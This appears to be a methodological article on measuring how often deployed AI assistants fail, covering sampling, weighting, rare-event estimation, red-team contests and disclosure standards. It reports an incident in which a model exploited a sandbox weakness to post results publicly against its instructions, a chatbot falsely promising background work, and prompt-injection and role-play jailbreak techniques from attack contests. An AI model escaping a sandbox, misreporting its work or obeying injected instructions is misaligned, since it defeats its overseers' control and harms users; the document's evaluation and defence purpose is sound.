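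*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a language-model grader's confidence to form the strata, and describes a way to assign more human reviews to strata where that confidence is lower. This puts human effort where mistakes are likely, but a grader can also be wrong when its confidence is high, so people still need to check some of its most confident judgements.

### Many conversations from the same user

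The formulas above treat conversations as independent, but a few persistent people can supply many of the conversations, as the trolls on the BlenderBot site did.

Kireyev's study shows how much this can matter. It compared chatbot refusals with answers to very similar requests to measure whether refusals made people less likely to send another message. In one group of 29,936 WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, all on somewhat risky subjects, a refusal appeared to raise the chance of another message by 8.2 percentage points (95% interval 6.0 to 10.3).

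Those conversations came from only 10,130 users, judging by their internet addresses. When Kireyev allowed for this, the standard error became 6.55 times as large and the interval widened to between −5.9 and 22.2, so the apparent effect could have been due to chance. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample size, the conversations were about as informative as 700 independent ones (29,936 ÷ 6.55²).

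Persistent users seem to explain the result. In that group, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated the request or tried harder to get around the refusal. Many other follow-ups were empty, which made the model try again.

No standard correction works for every log. In a group of 14,966 risky GPT-4o conversations from 10,399 users, the same adjustment widened the interval only from [−4.1, −1.7] to [−4.4, −1.5].

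Testers need this adjustment if, like most, they want to predict next month's failure rate, because chance affects who uses the system. If they want only the failure rate in last month's log and draw conversations at random, the ordinary standard error is correct, however many conversations each person had.

Suppose ten passengers each produced ten of the 100 flagged failures in the refund example. Next month there might easily be seven such passengers, or 13. The uncertainty in the number of flagged failures would be about 32%, instead of the roughly 9% the ordinary formula gives, and the overall standard error would rise from 0.100 to about 0.117 points. To calculate the standard error from real data, testers can repeatedly resample whole users, with all of their sampled conversations, and measure how much the estimate changes.

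Clustering also weakens the rule of three. If 1,000 clean conversations came from 50 people who each behaved consistently, they would provide little more information than 50 independent tests, and the upper limit would be closer to 6% than to 0.3%.

Taking only one conversation from each user avoids the clustering but changes the inclusion probabilities. If one user had 50 conversations and another had one, each of the first user's conversations is a fiftieth as likely to enter the sample as the second user's. Testers have to account for this in the weights, or they will under-represent the heaviest users, some of whom may be the most hostile.

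### Measuring rare events at Pinterest and OpenAI

Pinterest uses a version of this procedure to estimate how much of its content breaks its rules. Dobi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, describe a system that uses a model's scores to guide sampling, labels the sampled items with a language model, corrects for the sampling with weights, and monitors label quality. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) explains how the company checks its human and automatic labellers against a "golden set" of items that experts have labelled.

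OpenAI faced a harder version of the problem when it estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

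The percentages depend on whether they count users or messages. For psychosis and mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. For suicide, the two columns also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the results considerably. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where most people who test positive can be healthy. Estimating prevalence therefore requires reviewing samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, not just counting the flagged ones.

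Clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were desirable. OpenAI published its estimates without uncertainty intervals and says that they may change materially as its methods improve.

OpenAI also tested its models on a separate set of difficult conversations. On the mental health cases, the share of replies that fell short of its standards dropped from 73% to 8% after an update to GPT-5, a reduction of 89%. OpenAI estimated a smaller reduction, 65%, for challenging conversations on the same subject in recent real traffic.

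### Looking for conversations that upset the user

A classifier can flag only what its designers thought to look for. To find unexpected failures, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) searched ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. A language model then looked for anything ChatGPT had done to cause the decline, and grouped similar problems.

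In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user complained that all the data had gone. In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. A recruited user with an invented task would probably not have waited, and might never have run the macro.

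Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Worsening mood is therefore useful for finding failures but a weak measure of how common they are. If mood worsened in 10% of conversations and failures were twice as common there as in the rest, those conversations would contain only 18% of all failures.

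The missing failures would also be of particular kinds, because some users never notice that anything is wrong, and Liu and colleagues found that others praise a chatbot for answering inappropriate requests. Testers can still use a user's worsening mood to define a stratum, provided they also sample conversations in which the mood doesn't worsen.

The search also depends on which model does the judging. Sheahan compared three models on a test set with human labels, in which problems were more common than in real traffic. GPT-5 was best at finding real problems without raising false alarms, followed by o3 and then o1.

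### Importance sampling

Stratified sampling cannot measure a failure that is too rare to appear in any affordable sample. Researchers have therefore tried generating the failures deliberately and calculating how often they would occur naturally. This is importance sampling. Testers draw from an artificial distribution in which failures are common, then weight each result by

probability in real use ÷ probability in the artificial distribution

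If testers make an input 1,000 times as common as it is in real use, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. This is the same inverse-probability weighting, applied to a distribution instead of a log.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on very small language models. They generated inputs by picking each token at random according to fixed probabilities, and estimated how often the model's most likely next token would be a particular rare one. The true probabilities, measured with more than four billion random inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

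Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost never have produced the rare token. Importance sampling gave better estimates than methods that fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated from it, and both approaches beat a simple baseline representing ordinary sampling.

The scoring in this experiment used the true probabilities, which a tester would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined when an estimate is zero, and that they avoided this by using the true probabilities to adjust the estimates. It proposes another way of scoring, and a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be the last of six steps that each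 have a one-in-ten chance, given the step before.

A rail company could not use Wu and Hilton's method directly because the method requires the exact probability of every input, and nobody can calculate the probability that a passenger will type "ur train made me miss my nans birthday".

#### Rare answers to a known input

The mathematics is easier when the input is fixed and only the model's answer varies, because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could write. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request.

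They first showed that testing each request once can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely answer to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them.

To avoid generating so many answers, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make it more likely to comply. They collected harmful answers from this altered model and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling would have only about a 5% chance of finding even one harmful answer.

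The wording of a request can greatly change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of nearly every request, without trying to trick the target. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst of its 25 paraphrases. That result is not typical, but it shows how much a test can miss if its writers all phrase a request the same way.

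The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and most outside testers do not have this access for commercial models. It also relies on an automatic grader. Most importantly, it measures the risk for a fixed list of requests and not how often people send them. Angell and colleagues suggest that future work could model what ordinary users ask and use that model to estimate failure rates.

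#### Failures that the altered model does not produce

Importance sampling can give very inaccurate estimates if the altered model rarely makes the mistakes that matter. Reichherzer and colleagues saw this when estimating how often versions of Qwen3-8B wrote insecure code. Weighting worked well on short expressions with only one way to fail, but on longer code the altered model sometimes failed in different ways from the original. For one failure that occurred about 12 times in 100,000 attempts, the weighted estimate was about 77 times too low.

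Their alternative, ALE, finds the difference between a model before and after safety training, then applies that difference in reverse with increasing strength until failures become common. It measures the failure rate at that point and how quickly the rate is changing, then extrapolates back to the real model. For the failure that weighting underestimated 77-fold, ALE overestimated the rate by a factor of 1.3.

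Of ALE's 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. Each estimate used about 1,000 labelled answers and a larger number of unlabelled ones. But the tests covered only short coding tasks on one small model. The method also works only if testers have both versions of the model and if undoing the training makes the failure more common.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous inputs

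In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how bad the worst input would be among many more inputs than they had tested. They estimated each input's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond to it with a particular bad behaviour. This probability can be small but above zero even if the model has never misbehaved in response to that input.

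Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a fairly regular way as the number of inputs increases. If each probability is written as 10 to the power of −*k*, then under their model every tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies *k* by about the same factor. For example, if the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 inputs and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, *k* has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. The forecast for 10,000 inputs is then *k* = 2.67, a probability of about 0.2%, and for 100,000 inputs *k* = 1.78, or about 1.7%. In practice, they fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

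They tested this on requests, written by another model, for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all their settings, the forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The figure was 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

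Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 full answers to each request and checked whether they contained the key information. The forecasts remained accurate, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but a company would have to pay for the extra answers.

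A forecast from only ten inputs can change considerably depending on whether the test happens to include one dangerous request. Jones and colleagues also forecast for at most 1,000 times as many inputs as they tested, so the trend may not hold for the billions of messages a popular chatbot receives.

The most important assumption for an evaluation set is that its inputs come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test inputs from past use or a small public trial, and warn that attackers may change their methods in response to the model. If recruited users write the inputs instead, the ten most dangerous may all be polite requests. The method would then forecast the worst outcome among millions of polite requests, which could be far less serious than what one determined user achieves.

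## Adding attacks and messy inputs that the logs do not contain

A weighted sample can describe the conversations in a log, but it can't include conversations that haven't happened yet. A rail company launching its first assistant has no log. If a company starts letting an existing assistant issue refunds, its log will be full of timetable questions and won't show how passengers argue with the assistant when it can refund them.

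Attackers also adapt when a defence blocks them. Suppose several passengers got refunds last month by posing as the assistant's supervisor, and the company now blocks that claim. Replaying last month's attacks would give a failure rate near zero, even if this month's attackers pose as the rail regulator instead. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same problem in research on defences, where some with a reported attack success rate of 0% failed once attackers adapted to them.

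Testers therefore add inputs from outside the log. They turn known incidents into tests, make ordinary messages messier, and collect attacks from red teams, which are people or programs that try to make a system misbehave. Simulated users can supply more inputs, though testers decide how difficult those users are.

### Why an attack success rate is not a prevalence

An attack's success rate depends heavily on what the testers count as success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000 by hiding instructions in material that an AI agent would read during a task, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply.

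After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 attempts. Entrants submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The organisers then took 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and ran them on the other models. On this set, Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate rose to 2.5%, from 0.5% in the contest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose to 45%, from 8.5%.

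Like the results of any stress test, these figures do not account for how often a real agent meets an attack. If one email in 1,000 carried an attack that worked 3.2% of the time, about one email in 31,000 would compromise the agent. With one attack per 100,000 emails, it would be about one in 3.1 million.

Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to a single attack, because entrants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally surround their models. But the rates include beginners' attempts and early drafts. When the organisers reran attacks that had beaten the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. Someone who already has a working attack therefore has a much better chance of success than the contest average.

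Chouldechova and colleagues measured how far repeated attempts alone can raise the success rate. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older model, 50 times each, without tricks and with a setting that made its answers very random. Their grader recorded at least one success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, using a different grader, had reported 31% for single attempts at the same requests. Some of the requests were not harmful. Of ten that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one to be a clear violation.

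### Red teams and attack contests

Recruiting red teamers to act uncooperatively introduces its own selection bias, because they are mostly cooperative people who volunteer, read the instructions and follow the rules.

An early example comes from Anthropic. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on the company's models. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. One way to measure this concentration is

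effective number of attackers = 1 ÷ sum over people of (each person's share of the attacks)²

If the 50 busiest workers each contributed the same amount, and the other 274 each contributed the same smaller amount, the effective number of workers would be about 77. A less equal split within either group would lower that number. If each person's attacks were much alike, the collection would be no more varied than one from 77 equally active people. In the 2026 contest, the 50 most active of the 464 entrants accounted for about 88% of activity, which gives an effective number of at most 64.

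This concentration distorts only some results. When Ganguli and colleagues allowed for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill, their main comparison of models hardly changed. The concentration has more effect on the variety of attacks collected. In the most reusable family of attacks in the 2026 contest, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation. This worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, but all 63 near-identical examples came from one person, without whom the organisers might have missed it.

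Pay and instructions also shape what people try. Most of Anthropic's workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template that requested an insulting word for a group, changing the group and the word's first letter each time. Anthropic also asked workers to be creative and avoid obvious profanity, so the attacks probably contain too little of the swearing a furious passenger would type.

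Nobody tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, although the training data included code. Anthropic's staff got harmful answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character, an attack that does not appear in the workers' data.

Later contests paid for successful attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one with almost 2,000 participants, about 1.8 million attempts and $171,800 in prizes. The prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being the first to break a model. Rewarding the number of successes encourages people to reuse whatever works, although a prize for the first break gives them a reason to try other targets. The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* offered $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, so it favored short prompts, which someone seeking a refund has no particular reason to write.

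Testers also need to collect attacks against the system they plan to release. In the 2026 contest's collection, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much more vulnerable model, had a 0% success rate on Opus 4.5. A rail company that tests its new assistant only with attacks that beat the old one may see every attack fail and learn little about how the new one handles attacks designed for it.

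Kaur gives a way to calculate how strongly a failed attack suggests that a system is safe. Suppose an attack campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. The campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against the safe system as against the unsafe one. Fixed prompts would give much weaker evidence. If the unsafe system failed on one prompt in 1,000 and the safe one on one in 2,000, testers would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to match one failed campaign. But a campaign that would break both systems 90% of the time provides no evidence about which one the testers have. Testers can estimate the two rates by first trying the campaign on systems they already know to be weak or strong.

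### Incidents and limited releases

Some failures appear only when a system gains a new ability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed.

In one case, OpenAI had the model attempt a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the challenge's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its results on GitHub.

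The person giving the instructions did not need to be hostile for this to happen. Conflicting instructions are common in ordinary work, and an old log could easily contain the same request. In that log, the task would end harmlessly because the old model was not persistent enough to do anything else.

OpenAI paused access, built tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that examined whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity and then restored limited access. It gives no counts and warns that a replay does not always reproduce the original misbehaviour.

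OpenAI also reports that improving a model's results on these incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is encouraging because prompts chosen for past failures can be poor predictors of how often a new model will fail. But once developers have used an incident to fix a model, passing a test based on that incident may show only that the fix worked, so testers should withhold some incidents from the developers.

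Incidents enter a test only if somebody notices and reports them. A model that publishes something without permission is easy to notice, but one that gives hundreds of passengers the wrong platform may never appear in a report. Employees are also unusual users, so a rail company could instead offer its new refund feature to a random 1% of passengers, with a low limit on each payment. This would expose the assistant to some angry and confused people while limiting the cost of its mistakes.

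### Altered ordinary inputs

Testers can also take a clear message and add misspellings, change its tone or remove details. This lets them compare the system's responses to the same request before and after the change. The most detailed example is a medical study led by Abinitha Gourabathina. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often test models on exam questions, although people then use them for quite different tasks, such as judging how serious a case is.

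In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that should not have affected medical advice. They used 61 cancer cases, each with a patient's question, and 147 health questions from Reddit. (These total 208, though the paper elsewhere gives 225.) A simple program added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed the capitalisation. A language model, Llama 3 8B, swapped or removed references to the patient's gender, or made the message sound more uncertain or more colourful.

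Four models answered each version three times. For each answer, the researchers recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource. Models can answer the same message differently each time, so the researchers also reran the original messages and subtracted the changes that occurred without any alteration.

The table gives the results for advice about managing at home, in percentage points above that baseline. It leaves out the two gender changes. The last column uses clinicians' answers, which were available for only some of the messages.

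| Alteration | Advice changed | Care wrongly reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | **12.9** | **5.9** |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Overall accuracy did not change on the altered messages, even though models wrongly told people to stay at home more often. Other answers must have improved enough to compensate. A tester who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that messy writing did no harm.

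Gourabathina and colleagues also tested the models on 1,333 cases from medical exams and dermatology, presented as written summaries or as conversations with a simulated patient. Accuracy did fall on these cases, by 5 to 9 points depending on the alteration and the format. The cases came from clinicians' writing, so these results measure sensitivity to formatting more than the effect of how patients write.

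The results show that harmless-looking changes to messages can affect medical advice, but the exact figures are less certain. Llama 3 8B rewrote the tone and labelled the answers, and it was also one of the four models tested, although the researchers checked samples of its work. The colourful messages were about 10% to 15% longer than the originals, so length may explain part of their effect. The researchers say they wanted to show that answers change, and do not claim that a given alteration will reliably shift them in one direction.

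A change in a model's answer is not always a mistake, because a doctor might also react to a frightened tone. Two related projects therefore include human readers. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains 28,800 readings by models and 7,200 by people of original and altered cases. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares the accuracy of five models with that of clinicians after changes to gender and tone.

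#### Whether artificial errors resemble real ones

Random typos differ from the errors people make. A passenger typing on a phone hits neighbouring keys or accepts a wrong autocorrection. An anxious patient may avoid mentioning an embarrassing symptom, whereas a language model told to make a message sound unsure will probably just add phrases such as "I'm not certain". Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to use changes made by people.

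A rail company could check how realistic its artificial errors are by taking 200 careless messages from a log and writing a clear version of each. It would then add artificial errors to copies of the clear versions and test its assistant on all three sets. If the assistant failed on 10% of the real messages, 3% of the artificially messy ones and 1% of the clear ones, the artificial errors would reproduce only a small part of the difficulty caused by real carelessness.

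Missing details need separate treatment because removing a detail from a request can change the correct response. If a request for a ticket to York has no date, the assistant should ask for one, but it will fail a test that still requires a completed booking. Testers can keep the original expected response if the assistant can find the missing detail elsewhere, such as an address in the passenger's account. Otherwise, they have to write a new one.

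### Planning coverage with a grid

Without guidance, red teamers repeat the attacks they know. A coverage grid spreads their effort by setting a minimum number of inputs for each combination of important features. A rail company might use three levels of intent (ordinary, confused and hostile), three of skill (beginner, regular user and expert) and three of stakes (a timetable question, a payment and a safety emergency). That makes 27 cells, including some that few volunteers would think of, such as a confused beginner reporting smoke on a train.

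The minimum number of inputs per cell depends on how rare a failure the company wants to find. By the rule of three, 30 inputs per cell (810 in total) would probably produce at least one failure if the failure rate is 10%. If the rate is 1%, it would take about 300 per cell (8,100 in total). Several people should write the inputs for each cell, because 30 messages from one author may all test the same idea.

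A full grid can still omit cases its designers did not think of. The rail company's designers may plan for ticket fraud and insults but not for someone who asks about another passenger's bookings in order to follow that passenger. The omission would be harder to notice because the full grid would look complete.

Interviews with people who build and use such datasets suggest that this is a real problem. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) spoke to 22 of them for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming. Nineteen worked only on single-message attacks. One considered a dataset representative because it covered every category in a published list of risks, which assumes that the list is complete. Another had kept only the social stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and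 to people living in the United States.

Categories can also hide repetition. One interviewee had used BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions with more than 100 labelled harmful actions, and found that most entries reworded the same action. Requiring a minimum number of entries per cell therefore does little good if testers can meet it with paraphrases.

The alternative is to collect attacks first and sort them afterwards. One interviewee set 22 categories in advance, while another grouped real users' attacks into six types after reading them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that sorting afterwards can reveal unexpected harms but depends more on the researcher's judgement. Ganguli and colleagues drew up 20 topic labels after reviewing their most harmful conversations, but their reviewers still often chose "Other". Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list of attack types with open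 exploration.

A rail company could do this by reserving perhaps a fifth of its red team's time for attacks that fit no cell, and inviting people such as station staff and fraud investigators to take part. If several of these attacks had something in common, the company would add a cell for them.

### Keeping the two scores apart

Testers should keep the added inputs separate from the weighted log sample and never average the two scores. The added inputs were not sampled from real traffic, so they have no inclusion probabilities and no correct weights.

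Suppose an assistant fails in 6 of 2,000 randomly sampled real conversations (0.3%) and on 150 of 500 added attacks (30%). The average of the two rates is about 15%, which would be the overall failure rate if half of all conversations were attacks. Pooling the items instead gives 156 failures in 2,500, or 6.2%. If the red team then writes 500 more attacks of the same difficulty, the pooled rate rises to 10.2%, although the assistant has not changed.

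An average can also make a worse assistant look better. For example, a new version might fail on 20% of the attacks instead of 30%, but on 0.6% of real conversations instead of 0.3%. The average of the two rates would fall from about 15% to about 10%, even though the failure rate in real use had doubled.

The company can still use the added inputs to decide what to look for in its log. If the red team finds that the assistant will reveal another passenger's bookings, reviewers can search the log for similar requests and give them their own stratum in the next sample. The real requests then count towards the failure rate with their proper weights, while the red team's requests stay in the stress test.

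## Reporting where the inputs came from

Readers of a published failure rate cannot repeat the sampling behind it. If a rail company tells a regulator that its assistant fails in 0.5% of conversations, the regulator has to judge from the company's report whose conversations were sampled and who had no chance of being included.

### What to disclose

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known standard for documenting data. The idea comes from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. The table lists the information a reader of a test score needs next to the paper's questions for dataset creators.

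| What to report | Why a reader needs it | Question on the datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | To see whether the score covers their use | What purpose did the creators have, and what larger set did they sample? |
| Source and dates of the inputs | People's requests and habits change | How and when did the creators collect the data? |
| Who could not have been included | Weighting cannot restore them | If the sample is unrepresentative, why? |
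| Every filter, with the number removed | A small loss can hide many failures | What cleaning did the creators do? (No count required) |
| Inclusion probabilities | To check or redo the weighting | What were the sampling probabilities? |
| The interval | To see how far chance could move the score | None |
| Which scores are stress tests | To avoid reading them as prevalence | None |

A datasheet has no place for the last two items because it describes a dataset, not a test result. Gebru and colleagues also warn that a completed datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains or that the dataset measures the right thing.

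Testers should also publish the share and failure rate of each type of input, so that readers can recalculate the score for their own users. In the first rail example, the failure rates were 1% for ordinary inputs, 10% for careless ones and 30% for hostile ones. An operator who expects 80% ordinary, 15% careless and 5% hostile inputs can calculate an overall failure rate of 3.8%, provided that each type is about as difficult in its own traffic as in the test.

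### What current standards ask for

Data statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018 for language datasets, describe the situation in which people produced the text. They include whether it was scripted or spontaneous, which would distinguish an assigned refund request from a real one. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) lists data statements, along with datasheets, among the guidelines that define what dataset creators should document. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023) offers a template for data from online platforms, with questions about the errors that can enter at each step of collection.

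Dataset creators often leave out the collection and processing details that readers most need to judge selection bias, including who is missing from the data. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports that the sections on collection and processing were the least complete in the public documentation it examined, while the section on uses was the most complete.

Official guidance on AI testing is newer and covers only part of the problem. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out best practice agreed by nine countries and the European Union. For a customer-facing application, it advises testers to approximate real use in prompt format, interaction style and task complexity. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires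 developers to demonstrate external validity, meaning that test results hold in real conditions.

But the guidance excludes red-teaming, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. It would not cover a rail company's stress test or its estimate of prevalence.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026 and limits it to automated benchmarks. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft asks testers to define their objectives, quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual items and qualify their claims. The Princeton researchers also want testers to report how severe the failures were and how results change when someone rephrases a request. Reporting the effect of rephrasing would help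 expose a test whose writers all phrased their requests in the same tidy way.

Testers have less guidance on evidence from real users. NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI after release, and its report (NIST, 2026) records repeated calls for guidance on field studies.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes a stricter approach, in which regulators would require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. One such assumption is that the test tasks are a valid stand-in for real ones, and "our volunteers write like our customers" is a version of it. Development would halt if a developer could not justify its assumptions adequately. This seems out of proportion for a booking assistant, but the company could still state its assumption about volunteers and the evidence for it.

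OpenAI's recent system cards meet some of these requirements. The card for GPT-5.5 labels its difficult prompts as unrepresentative and gives a separate estimate for recent traffic. Williams and colleagues later published figures for GPT-5.4 that show why a reader needs both. On the card's difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, the failure rate fell from 7.7% for the model's predecessor to 0.0%. In real use, it fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. For violence, the model failed on 16.9% of the difficult prompts, more than 1,200 times its rate of 13.7 per 100,000 replies in real use. Their paper also gives the dates, exclusions and sampling method behind the real-use rates, which a buyer would need to apply them.

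### A model report

A short report can hold everything in the disclosure table. This one describes an invented version of the rail assistant that can issue refunds.

| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| Target distribution | Passengers' conversations with version 4 in the company's app, September 2026 |
| Source | Deployment log for 1–30 September, 412,000 conversations |
| Removed | 61,000 from people who had opted out of review, 22,000 with screenshots, 9,000 from automated programs |
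| Remaining | 320,000 conversations |
| Could not have been included | Banned customers, people without the app, people who gave up on earlier versions |
| Definition of failure | The assistant promised or paid money that was not due, or revealed another passenger's booking |
| Sample | 800 of 8,000 flagged conversations (1 in 10) and 2,400 of 312,000 unflagged ones (1 in 130), all labelled by people |
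| Failures found | 96 flagged, 6 unflagged |
| **Prevalence** | **0.54% of conversations (95% interval about 0.4% to 0.8%)** |
| Forecast recorded on 25 August | 0.40% |
| If the unreviewed 83,000 failed three times as often | 0.77% |
| **Stress test (not a prevalence)** | **88 of 400 attacks succeeded (22%)**, with one attempt each, written by 25 people in October 2026 |

The interval allows for chance in drawing and reading the September sample. It does not cover wrong labels, a change in who uses the assistant, or the 83,000 conversations that nobody could review. The report therefore tests an assumption about those conversations separately. The stress test has no interval because the company did not draw the attacks at random from a defined population.

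A single score would pool all 3,600 items. Since 190 of them were failures, the company could announce that its assistant had "passed 94.7% of tests". That is a failure rate of 5.3%, which is about ten times the prevalence and a quarter of the stress-test rate, and readers could not work out either figure from it.

### How consent can thin the tail

The conversations removed for privacy, which came from 61,000 people, may differ from the rest. A passenger might explain a refund claim by describing a panic attack on the platform, a miscarriage or a court date. People in distress or doing something embarrassing may be the least willing to let a company read what they wrote, and the assistant may handle such messages badly because they are long and emotional and include few booking details.

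The strength of this effect is still an open question, so the figures below are invented. Suppose that 2% of conversations are sensitive in this way, and that the assistant fails in 20% of them and 1% of the others. The company could review conversations unless the person objects (an opt-out rule) or only if the person agrees (an opt-in rule).

| | All conversations | Opt-out rule | Opt-in rule |
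|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations available | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Sensitive conversations available | 100% | 40% | 4% |
| Sensitive share of the available log | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Measured failure rate | 1.38% | 1.19% | 1.08% |
| Share of failures that are sensitive | 29% | 17% | 8% |

The overall failure rate falls only modestly, so the company might not notice anything wrong. But a problem that causes more than a quarter of all failures now seems to cause only one in 13, so a team that fixes the most common problems first will delay fixing it.

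The bias arises because the two groups differ in how willing they are to opt in, not because the consent rule is strict. If 20% of both groups opted in, the company would have a smaller sample but no bias. Weighting could correct the imbalance only if the company knew how many sensitive conversations it couldn't read, and the consent rule prevents it from finding out by reading them.

The effect could also go in the opposite direction. Someone in distress may never open the settings page, and someone who feels cheated may be eager for the company to read what they wrote.

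#### Options and their costs

| Option | What it costs in privacy | What it costs in evidence |
|---|---|---|
| De-identification | A story can identify someone without a name | Missing details can change the system's answer or a reviewer's judgement |
| Aggregate reporting | People or programs inside the company still read the conversations | Outsiders cannot check the labels, and hiding small counts hides rare failures |
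| Donated data | Conversations may mention people who never agreed, and nobody can recall a published copy | Donors select themselves, and their conversations may be old or come from another product |
| Outside auditors working inside the company | More people read private messages | Readers must trust the auditors and the access they received |

Williams and colleagues combined the first two. Software removed account-linked identifiers and identifying information before analysis, and they published only rates and statistical comparisons. But a message can identify its writer without containing a name. Colleagues would recognise whoever wrote "I'm the one who fainted on the 8:15 from Leeds." If the software also deletes the train details, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the assistant gave the right refund.

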